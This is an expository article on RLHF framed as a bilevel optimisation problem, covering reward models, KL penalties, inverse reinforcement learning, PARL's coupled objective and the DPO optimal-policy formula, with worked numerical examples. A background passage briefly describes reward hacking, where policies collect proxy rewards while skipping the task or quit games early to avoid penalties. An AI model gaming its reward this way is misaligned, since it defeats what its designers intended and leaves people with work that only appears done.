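# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a bilevel optimisation problem, and the role of inverse reinforcement learning

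## Background: human feedback, inverse reinforcement learning and nested optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system, most often a large language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a scoring function to those comparisons, then train the model further towards responses that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an older method that starts from examples of good behaviour and infers a scoring function that would explain them. In both, someone chooses a scoring function, trains a learner to do what it rewards, and judges the choice by the learner's behaviour. Optimisation theorists call this a *bilevel* problem because the problem of training the learner is nested inside the problem of choosing the scoring function.

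Bilevel optimisation is older than IRL and RLHF. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described markets with a leader and a follower. According to *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization* (Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues, 2021), Bracken and McGill first used the nested formulation in 1973, to find the cheapest mix of weapons for a military purpose, and Candler and Norton discussed multilevel problems in 1977. IRL in its modern form dates from 2000. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning from pairwise preferences instead of numerical rewards. Later authors usually cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the seminal reference, although that paper still used the earlier name, preference-based reinforcement learning.

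### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy tries actions, each action receives a number called the *reward*, and training makes well-rewarded actions more probable. For a language model, the state is the prompt $x$, the action is the response $y$, and the policy is the model itself, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's adjustable parameters. The reward $r(x,y)$ scores the whole response.

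Treating a whole response as one action is a convenience. A language model really produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response of $m$ tokens is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

One can also describe the model as taking a long series of small actions, where the state is the prompt and the tokens so far. This is compatible with treating the whole response as one action because appending a token has exactly one result, whereas a robot that takes a step may slip. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) points out that the states therefore form a tree with deterministic branches. Each response is one path through the tree, and a reward for the response is a reward at the end of that path. The token view matters mostly inside the training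 algorithms, some of which estimate how much each token contributed to the final score.

Traditionally, a designer wrote the reward by hand, which works for a board game but badly for much else. Success may be hard to define, or it may come too rarely to learn from. In the second case, designers add smaller rewards for things that usually go along with success, and the policy may learn to collect those and skip the task. Kaufmann and colleagues list cases of this *reward hacking* (scoring well on the reward while doing badly by the standard it was meant to capture), including agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. Nobody has a formula for a good reply to an awkward email, but people can write such a reply or pick the better of two, and RLHF as practised on language models uses both abilities.

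### From demonstrations to a reward model

The raw material is a pre-trained model, which has learned to predict the next token on a very large body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3). Such a model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer a question. Developers usually begin to change that with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model on *demonstrations*: prompts paired with responses from an expert. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about an overdue assignment. The demonstration is a polite draft with an apology, a reason and a new date. Training minimises

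$$\ell_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi^E(\cdot|x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's own policy and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. In plain words, the training procedure raises the probability of each token the expert wrote. This is behaviour cloning, the oldest kind of imitation learning, under another name.

The SFT loss has a second reading that needs a quantity used throughout the subject. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

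$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^E\|\pi_\theta)$, the divergence of the expert from the model. This divergence is weighted by the expert's probabilities, so the loss is large when the model gives almost no probability to something the expert writes. The model therefore tends to spread its probability over everything the expert might do.

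SFT contains no reward at all. The next stage supplies one, from *comparisons*. For a prompt $x$ an annotator sees two responses and marks one as better; call the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. (In the example of the late assignment, the losing response advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.) The developers then need a rule connecting a numerical reward to a yes-or-no judgement, and the usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

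$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. If one response has a reward of 2.000 and the other 1.153, the gap is 0.847. Since $\sigma(0.847) = 1/(1 + e^{-0.847}) \approx 0.70$, the model predicts that annotators prefer the first response 70% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and doubling the gap to 1.694 gives about 84%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

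This formula can be derived from a model of how people choose. Suppose a person comparing two responses perceives each one's reward with some random error and picks whichever looks higher at that moment. If the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of each choice is exactly the logistic expression above. Choice models of this family long predate language models. According to Zeng and colleagues, researchers first used them to study how people tell sensory stimuli apart and how city travellers choose between means of transport.

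Fitting the reward model is ordinary statistics from here. Let $r_\phi$ be a neural network with parameters $\phi$ that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Training picks the $\phi$ that makes the recorded judgements most probable, or equivalently minimises

$$\ell_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a reward model assigns a 70% probability to the annotator preferring one response over another. If the annotator picks that response, the loss on the comparison is $-\log 0.7$, about 0.36. If the annotator picks the other, the loss is $-\log 0.3$, about 1.20, and the parameter update is larger.

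The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single scale of reward underlies all the judgements. An example from Zeng and colleagues shows how this can fail even when every annotator is consistent. Three people rank three responses, the first in the order 3, 1, 2, the second in the order 2, 3, 1, and the third in the order 1, 2, 3. When their votes are pooled, response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1, each by two to one. Each majority would require a reward gap of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ in the winner's favour, which is impossible because the three gaps must sum to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward. How often real annotators disagree in this pattern is an empirical question, but a reward model trained on pooled comparisons cannot represent it.

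### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

With the reward model in hand, the developers train the policy to score well on it. They do not let it score well by any means whatever. The standard objective is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big],$$

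where the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which this stage starts, usually the one that came out of SFT. The second term is the *KL penalty*: a cost, weighted by the constant $\beta$, for moving the policy's probabilities away from the reference. The annotators judged a limited range of text, and the reward model's scores for anything very different are guesswork, so it's sensible to charge for leaving familiar ground.

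To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 0.847 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. Three candidate policies compare as follows.

| Probability of the better response | Expected reward | KL divergence from reference | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
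| 70% | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.78 |

At $\beta = 1$ the cautious policy does better than both extremes. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty has little effect, and the best of the three policies is the one that always gives the better response.

With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a prompt has more than $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, far too many to compute the expected reward by summing over them, so training uses samples. The policy generates some responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, weights each adjustment by the reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common alternative, also limits how far a single update can move the policy. Both need samples from the current policy,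 called *on-policy data*, because the objective is an average over $\pi_\theta$, which changes with every update. A fixed dataset of demonstrations or comparisons is not on-policy, because its responses were written by an expert or an earlier model, and they become less representative of the current policy as training continues.

Models trained with the full RLHF pipeline tend to outperform models trained with SFT alone. Zeng and colleagues call this pattern widely observed and attribute it partly to exploration, since the policy can find responses better than any demonstration. They add that comparisons usually cost less to collect than expert-written responses. RLHF is no longer the only kind of reinforcement learning used to train language models. In mathematics and programming, a checker can test whether the answer is right, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning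 models largely on rewards of this sort. DeepSeek still used some human input. A version trained purely on rule-based rewards mixed languages in its answers, and DeepSeek brought back fine-tuning on demonstrations and preferences in the later stages.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

RLHF learns a reward from comparisons, whereas IRL learns one from demonstrations, which SFT only copies. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is maximising, given its observed, optimal behaviour in a known environment. They identified the main difficulty, which is that very many reward functions fit. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. They therefore preferred rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues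 (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the agent is perfect. In their model, the probability of a course of action is proportional to the exponential of its reward, and the learner picks the reward that makes the observed behaviour most likely. Their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The reward they recovered assigned values to kinds of road and kinds of turn, and it predicted the drivers' routes on held-out trips better than the rival methods they tried.

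Kaufmann and colleagues list four drawbacks of demonstrations that may help explain why comparisons became the preferred feedback for language models: demonstrations don't fully determine the reward, they require someone who can do the task well, a learner struggles to surpass the demonstrator, and people often don't act as they would want a machine to act. The second and fourth points seem right, though limited. The first separates the two methods less than it appears to, because comparisons don't fully determine the reward either. As the arithmetic above showed, they determine differences in reward but not its absolute level.

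### One problem inside another

A *bilevel optimisation problem* has two decision-makers, or at least two decisions, in a fixed order. Write $u$ for the upper-level choice and $v$ for the lower-level one. The general form is

$$\min_{u,\,v}\; F(u,v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \in S(u), \qquad S(u) = \arg\min_{v'}\, f(u,v').$$

The upper level wants $F$ to be small. It controls only $u$, while $v$ comes from somebody else's problem, the minimisation of $f$, in which $u$ appears as a given. $S(u)$ is the set of solutions to that inner problem, the *best responses* to $u$. (Either level may have further constraints, which the formula leaves out. To maximise something, minimise its negative.)

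Setting a road toll is a standard example of bilevel optimisation. *Newton-type method for bilevel programs with linear lower level problem* (2020) treats a whole network, in which a road authority sets tolls on some links to maximise its revenue and travellers choose routes to minimise their own costs. In a simpler version, a motorway runs beside a slower free road, and 1,000 drivers value the time the motorway saves them at amounts spread evenly from €0 to €10. At a toll of $t$ euros, a driver takes the motorway if the saving is worth more than $t$, so $1000 - 100t$ drivers do. Revenue is $t(1000 - 100t)$, which peaks at €2,500 when the toll is €5 and 500 drivers pay it.

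The inner problem acts here as a constraint on the outer one. If the authority could set both the toll and the traffic, it would choose a toll of €10 and 1,000 drivers, and collect €10,000. The motorway could carry that many drivers, but at €10 none would come. Requiring that drivers do what suits them leaves only the combinations of toll and traffic on the line $1000 - 100t$, and the authority has to find its optimum among these. Kleinert and colleagues call the problem without the requirement of inner optimality the *high-point relaxation*. Its solution gives a bound on what the leader can achieve, but as the toll example shows, the bound can be very loose. They also write the requirement as an inequality, $f(u,v) \le \varphi(u)$, where $\varphi(u)$ is the lowest cost that the lower level can reach given $u$. Unlike an ordinary constraint, this one has a right-hand side that can only be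 evaluated by solving an optimisation problem.

Ignoring the drivers' response also leads to bad decisions about small changes to the toll. With 500 drivers paying €5, an authority that assumed traffic was fixed would expect each extra euro on the toll to raise revenue by €500. But each extra euro also sends away 100 drivers who were paying €5, which loses revenue at the same rate. A toll of €5 is best because these two effects cancel there, and the authority cannot find it if its calculation leaves out the drivers' reaction.

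In the general form, the lower level may have several best responses that differ in value to the upper level. The *optimistic* version of the problem assumes the response that is best for the upper level, and the *pessimistic* version assumes the worst. Bilevel problems are also hard to solve. Even when both objectives and all constraints are linear, the set of feasible solutions can be nonconvex or disconnected, and the problem is strongly NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Whether a particular bilevel problem is manageable depends heavily on its lower level, as Kleinert and colleagues stress.

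Stackelberg's market has the same structure, with two firms. *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025) works through a version in which both firms make an identical product at a cost of $c$ per unit, and the price falls as total output rises, reaching zero at an output of $\alpha$. The leader commits to a quantity $q_1$. The follower sees it and chooses its own most profitable quantity, $(\alpha - c - q_1)/2$. The leader can predict this response, so it maximises its own profit by choosing $(\alpha-c)/2$, and the follower then chooses $(\alpha-c)/4$. If the price is $\alpha - q_1 - q_2$ and $\alpha - c = 12$, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower makes 3 and earns 9. Had they chosen at the same time, each would have made 4 and earned 16. The leader's advantage depends on its commitment to a quantity. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would earn more by cutting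 back to 4.5, but if the follower expected that, it would make more than 3. A *Stackelberg game* is any game in which a leader commits first and a follower gives its best response.

The leader and follower in a bilevel problem need not be two parties with opposed interests. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes a case from structural engineering in which the upper level chooses the shape and material of a structure and the lower level is mechanical equilibrium, the state into which the loaded structure settles. Another use, listed in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), is choosing hyperparameters in machine learning (settings fixed before training, such as the weight on a penalty), with the training of the model as the inner problem. RLHF is closer to these examples than to a price war, because the designer sets a reward at the upper level and the lower level is a training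 run.

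## RLHF written as a two-level problem

Writing RLHF as a bilevel problem means stating what the designer wants and how it depends on the trained policy. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues proposed a general way to do this in *PARL* (2023; ICLR 2024). The designer chooses the parameters of a reward to maximise an objective whose value depends on the policy that is optimal for that reward.

### The designer's problem and the policy's problem

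PARL deals with tasks that take many steps, such as a simulated robot opening a door. At step $t$ the robot is in state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$, and the environment then moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$. A *trajectory* $\tau$ is the full record of states and actions in one attempt. The reward $r_\phi(s,a)$ scores each step, and $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters (PARL's own letter is $\nu$). The lower level is ordinary reinforcement learning with that reward:

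$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho(\cdot;\theta)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, r_\phi(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The distribution $\rho(\tau;\theta)$ gives the probability of each trajectory under the policy. It is the product of the probability of the starting state and, for every step, the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. The best response has parameters $\theta^*(\phi)$, which depend on the reward parameters $\phi$.

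The upper level belongs to the designer:

$$\max_\phi\; G\big(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)\big), \qquad G\big(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho(\cdot;\theta^*(\phi))}\big[U_\phi(\tau)\big] + Z(\phi).$$

$U_\phi(\tau)$ is the designer's score for a trajectory. $Z(\phi)$ is an optional term that depends only on the reward parameters, such as a penalty on extreme values. The reward parameters can affect $G$ directly, through $U_\phi$ and $Z$, and indirectly, through $\theta^*(\phi)$. The indirect effect makes the problem bilevel, because changing the reward changes the optimal policy and so the trajectories that the designer scores.

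$G$ has a definite value only if each reward has a single best response, which Chakraborty and colleagues assume. The assumption fails when the reward is zero everywhere, and the designer's score then depends on which optimal policy the training finds. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, allow for ties and break them by choosing the optimal policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. They prove that this policy is unique under a condition on how widely the policies explore. The best response also approaches this policy if one adds a small bonus for randomness to the reward and shrinks the bonus to zero. In language-model training, the KL penalty also removes ties, because with $\beta > 0$ exactly one distribution over responses is optimal. PARL's lower level has no KL penalty, but adding one doesn't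 change the form of the upper level.

### RLHF as a special case

To get RLHF from this general form, Chakraborty and colleagues make the designer's score a matter of comparisons. The optimal policy produces two trajectories, $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$, and a person picks the better one. Let $c=1$ if the person picks $\tau_0$ and $c=0$ otherwise. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each verdict from the total reward along each trajectory, $R_\phi(\tau)=\sum_t r_\phi(s_t,a_t)$:

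$$P_\phi(\tau_0\succ\tau_1)=\sigma\big(R_\phi(\tau_0)-R_\phi(\tau_1)\big).$$

The upper-level problem is then

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\tau_1\sim\rho(\cdot;\theta^*(\phi)),\;c}\Big[c\,\log P_\phi(\tau_0\succ\tau_1)+(1-c)\log P_\phi(\tau_1\succ\tau_0)\Big],$$

where $c$ follows the human distribution of verdicts, which the designer can learn about only by asking people. The lower-level problem stays as it was.

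For a language model, a trajectory is a single response $y$ to a prompt $x$. With the usual KL penalty the whole problem reads

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(\cdot|x)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big],$$

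where the annotator decides which of $y_1$ and $y_2$ is the winner $y_w$. The expression in square brackets is the one from ordinary reward-model training. The change is in where the pairs come from. In ordinary training they come from a dataset, and here they come from the policy that the reward itself has produced.

The upper level in this special case measures how well the reward model predicts people's judgements of the policy's behaviour, not how good that behaviour is. If a policy produced two bad responses to every prompt, the designer's objective would still be high as long as the reward model reliably predicted which response people disliked less.

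### Was PARL first, and were earlier pipelines wrong?

Chakraborty and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, PARL is the first formulation of RLHF as a bilevel problem that generalises the existing ones. But Liu, Bai and colleagues had already written preference-based reinforcement learning as a bilevel problem in *Meta-Reward-Net* (NeurIPS 2022), and they too believed they were the first to do so. Since preference-based reinforcement learning is the older name for much of what people now call RLHF, the broad version of PARL's claim is hard to sustain. A narrower version is easier to defend, because Meta-Reward-Net evaluates its reward on a store of labelled comparisons, while in PARL the distribution of the comparisons depends on the policy. Standard bilevel theory with random data doesn't cover this dependence either, though Chakraborty and colleagues found one earlier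 exception in the optimisation literature, which did not concern reinforcement learning.

PARL also claims that existing RLHF pipelines ignore how the comparison data depend on the policy, and so fit the reward to "an incorrect objective". The pipelines it criticises include the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues and two later methods for simulated robots, PEBBLE (2021) and SURF (2022). PARL itself describes these methods as collecting comparisons from the policy as it learns. They train a policy on the current reward, show people pairs of its trajectories, refit the reward to the answers, and repeat. PARL's objection is that the refitting step treats the collected pairs as given, although a different reward would have led to a different policy and different pairs. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) describes PARL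 as concurrent work that introduces a "corrected" reward objective.

Whether it is a correction depends on what the reward is for, as a small example shows. A prompt has two possible responses, and annotators prefer the better one 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.847. The reference policy gives each response probability 1/2. For a gap of $g$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the better response probability $\sigma(g/\beta)$. The policy then generates two responses independently, and if they are identical, the annotator picks one at random with equal probability. The table compares the true gap with the gap that maximises PARL's upper objective.

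| KL weight β | Reward gap | Predicted preference for the better response | Policy's probability of the better response | Pairs with two different responses | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.847 (true) | 70% | 70% | 42% | −0.6586 |
| 1 | 0.72 (optimal for PARL) | 67% | 67% | 44% | −0.6577 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 (true) | 70% | 99.98% | 0.04% | −0.6931 |
| 0.1 | 0.145 (optimal for PARL) | 54% | 81% | 31% | −0.6850 |

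At $\beta=0.1$, optimising the coupled objective exactly gives an estimated preference of 54%, though the true figure is 70%. Under the true reward, the policy favours one response so strongly that almost every pair consists of two identical responses, and the verdict between them is random. Understating the reward keeps the policy more varied, so more pairs contain different responses and the verdicts are easier to predict. The older procedure alternates between collecting pairs and refitting the reward. With enough pairs, it recovers the true reward gap of 0.847 from any policy that sometimes gives each response.

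A developer would discard identical pairs, which would remove the distortion if there were only two possible responses. With three or more, the distortion would generally persist, because the developer could still raise the likelihood by steering the policy towards pairs on which nearly all annotators agree.

So the comparison with the toll authority, which went wrong by ignoring the drivers' reaction, is only partly apt. The authority wanted revenue, which did depend on the drivers. In RLHF, the designer maximises the likelihood of the comparisons in order to learn an accurate reward. A designer who raises that likelihood by changing which questions people have to answer has not learned more about what they prefer.

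PARL's concern about the data is still reasonable. A reward model with limited capacity or limited data can't be accurate everywhere, so it should be accurate on the responses the policy actually gives. The true gap at $\beta=0.1$ is also a problem for the older procedure, because only about one pair in 2,400 would contain two different responses. But a developer can address both problems by choosing the pairs well, for example by drawing some from earlier policies, without putting the policy's reaction into the reward objective. Chakraborty and colleagues do report better results than PEBBLE and SURF on simulated robot tasks, but this is evidence about their whole algorithm, not the objective alone.

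### When the two levels separate

In much of RLHF practice, developers can fit the reward model without considering how the policy will react to it. Suppose the dataset of comparisons $\mathcal{D}$ is fixed. The upper-level problem is to minimise the reward-model loss $\ell_{\text{RM}}(\phi)$ on $\mathcal{D}$, which depends only on the reward gaps between the recorded winners and losers, not on the policy parameters $\theta$. The lower-level problem can still be written as a constraint, but it rules out no choice of $\phi$, because every reward has a best-response policy under the KL penalty. The best reward is therefore the same with or without the constraint, so the developer can fit the reward model first, freeze it, and then train the policy. Zeng and colleagues describe the standard procedure in this order.

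The high-point relaxation, which drops the requirement of inner optimality, does not change the optimal value of the outer problem here. The toll authority would be in the same position if its only aim were to match the toll on a neighbouring motorway. Drivers would still react, but the authority would not need to predict how.

A drawback of the separation is that an upper level consisting only of $\ell_{\text{RM}}$ gives no basis for choosing between two reward models that fit the comparisons equally well. Because a finite dataset does not determine the reward of many responses, the two models can still disagree about responses that no annotator saw, and their best-response policies may behave very differently. A designer who examined both policies might see at once that one was worse.

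RLHF is therefore bilevel in substance if the designer's objective changes when the policy changes and the reward parameters stay the same. Otherwise, the nested notation is harmless but adds nothing. The table applies this test to the main cases.

| Case | What the designer's objective depends on | Are the levels coupled? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparison dataset | The reward model | No | Fitting a reward model once, then training a chatbot on it |
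| Comparisons collected on-policy | The reward model and the policy that generates the pairs | Yes | A simulated robot with new comparisons during training |
| Objective that scores the policy itself | How well the policy fits human data | Yes, in general | Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations |
| Separate goal of the designer | Some consequence of the policy's behaviour | Yes | A government setting taxes for households |
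| Reward written by hand or computed by a checker | People's opinion of the trained policy | Yes, through people, between training runs | Developers changing how they train a reasoning model after seeing its output |

### Comparisons from the current policy

A fixed dataset also came from some policy, usually the fine-tuned model at the start of RLHF. Later changes to the reward can't alter what that model wrote, so the dataset doesn't couple the two levels. Coupling begins when developers collect more comparisons. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely run the pipeline in a single pass, and developers keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies.

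A small-scale experiment in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) takes benchmark tasks that researchers commonly treat as single-level and recasts them as bilevel. The upper level fits a reward to comparisons between short segments of the current policy's trajectories. After an initial period of exploration, the algorithm collects new comparisons every 20,000 steps, up to a total of 500. A scripted teacher replaces the human and always picks the segment with the higher true reward. The algorithm also trains several reward models and selects the pairs on which their predictions differ most, so the pairs are not the plain random sample from the policy that PARL's formula assumes.

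Between two requests for feedback, such a system works with a fixed dataset, so the argument for separation applies. Over the whole run, however, the reward fitted in one round affects the data for the next. The older pipelines treat the rounds as a chain of separate problems, while PARL tries to choose the reward to account for its effect on later data. This dependence remains even if algebra removes the lower level. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) rewrites an on-policy bilevel objective of this kind as a problem in the policy alone, but the policy still determines which responses people compare.

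### Objectives that score the policy

The levels can also be coupled when all the human data have already been collected. In Meta-Reward-Net, the inner level uses the learned reward to train a *Q-function*, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, and a policy that relies on it. The outer level uses the Q-values of the first state and action in each segment to predict which segment people preferred in a labelled dataset. The algorithm then adjusts the reward to improve the next Q-function's predictions. Liu and colleagues also keep the ordinary reward-model loss. They argue that the method needs both losses, the ordinary one to keep the reward consistent with the comparisons and the outer one to make it useful for training. They report the clearest gains when labels are few.

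*Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (2024) does something similar for fine-tuning. Its inner problem trains a policy on the reward, and its outer problem evaluates whether the fine-tuned policy agrees with human preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning can also be written as a two-level problem. In Zeng and colleagues' version for language models, the upper level searches for the reward whose optimal policy gives the expert's demonstrations the highest probability. The demonstrations can come from a stored set, but evaluating the objective requires knowing the optimal policy.

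The table includes "in general" because there is a special case in which the levels separate again. This happens when the policy is exactly optimal under the KL penalty and the designer reads the policy's preferences from how much more or less probable it makes each response than the reference policy does. Scoring those preferences on stored comparisons then gives the same number as scoring the reward itself.

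### Designers with a goal of their own

The coupling is clearest when the designer wants something other than a good reward model. *PARL* gives three examples, two of which involve robots. In the first, a robot arm carries components to a workbench, and the designer chooses where to put the bench. The arm's reward penalises fast movement and distance from the bench. The designer wants the arm to use little energy, which depends on the movements the arm learns for each bench position. In the second, a robot learns to reach a goal in a maze. The designer can move the goal from the far corner, with a penalty that grows with the distance, and weighs that penalty against the reward the robot then collects.

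The remaining example is taxation. A government sets tax rates on income and consumption to maximise social welfare, and households decide how many hours to work and what to buy. The government can't find the best rates from past behaviour alone, because people will work and spend differently under new rates. *Principal-Driven Reward Design and Agent Policy Alignment via Bilevel-RL* describes such cases in economic terms, with a principal who has broad goals and an agent who responds to incentives.

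Economists and engineers use the same two-level form for several other problems. In *incentive design*, a planner adjusts payments or taxes so that self-interested agents produce a good overall result. In *reward shaping*, a designer adds extra rewards to help a policy learn, but judges the result by the original reward. Shen and colleagues give a general formulation that covers both, as well as Stackelberg games in which the follower solves a reinforcement-learning problem. It allows the leader to affect the follower's environment as well as its reward. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) adds meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a system to learn new tasks quickly. A method for one of these problems may therefore carry over to RLHF, provided that the RLHF problem is coupled.

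### When people are the upper level

Some training uses a reward that isn't learned. An engineer writes it by hand, or a program checks the answer, and the policy maximises the result. Formally this is a single-level problem with a fixed $r$, but someone had to choose $r$, usually over several attempts. *REBEL* (2023) notes that designers often arrive at a reward by trial and error or expert engineering, which is slow and doesn't always work. Its example is a robot navigating outdoors, whose reward may have to balance travel time, distance, the risk of collisions, social norms and fuel. An engineer might pick some weights, train the robot, see it cut across a group of pedestrians, and raise the weight on social norms. This is a bilevel procedure in which a person evaluates the upper objective, and each evaluation requires a training run.

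Checker-based rewards for reasoning models also contain choices of this kind. Zeng and colleagues describe a reproduction of DeepSeek's R1 whose reward has two parts. A response gets 1 for the correct format and −1 for an incorrect one. Its answer gets 2 if it is fully right, −1.5 if it is partly wrong, and −2 if it is missing or the checker can't read it. A partly wrong answer therefore scores only half a point more than an unreadable one, but 3.5 points less than a right one. No dataset determined these numbers, and different ones could make the policy behave differently.

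This reward also has no term for the language of the response. It covers only format and correctness, so it does not penalise the language mixing that DeepSeek ran into. People noticed the mixing in the trained model and responded with the extra fine-tuning stages, which went beyond changing reward weights. A human designer can therefore respond to a fault that the written objective does not describe, and can change parts of the training that PARL's upper level leaves fixed because it controls only $\phi$. But people can do this only for faults they notice, and only as often as they can afford another training run.

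## Solving the lower level exactly, and reducing two levels to one

A bilevel problem becomes much easier if one can write down the solution of its lower level. This is possible for RLHF with a KL penalty, because a short formula gives the optimal policy for any reward. Nobody can evaluate that formula for a language model, but its inverse is easy to use. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that uses the inverse to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

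### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

Take one prompt $x$ and one reward $r$, and let $\pi(\cdot|x)$ be any distribution over responses. The lower-level objective for this prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

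The right-hand side only moves the reward inside the logarithm. Its denominator gives each response a weight, and these weights generally don't sum to one. Dividing them by their sum $Z(x)$, the *normaliser*, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*_r(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

In terms of this distribution, the objective equals

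$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*_r(\cdot|x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The first is never positive, and it reaches zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*_r$. So $\pi^*_r$ is the unique best response to the reward.

The optimal policy therefore multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. In the earlier example, the two responses had rewards of 0.847 and 0, and each had a reference probability of 0.5. At $\beta=1$ the weights are $0.5\times2.33\approx1.17$ and 0.5, which gives probabilities of 70% and 30%. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor for the better response rises to about 4,770, which gives it the 99.98% probability in the earlier table. A response to which the reference policy assigns zero probability keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

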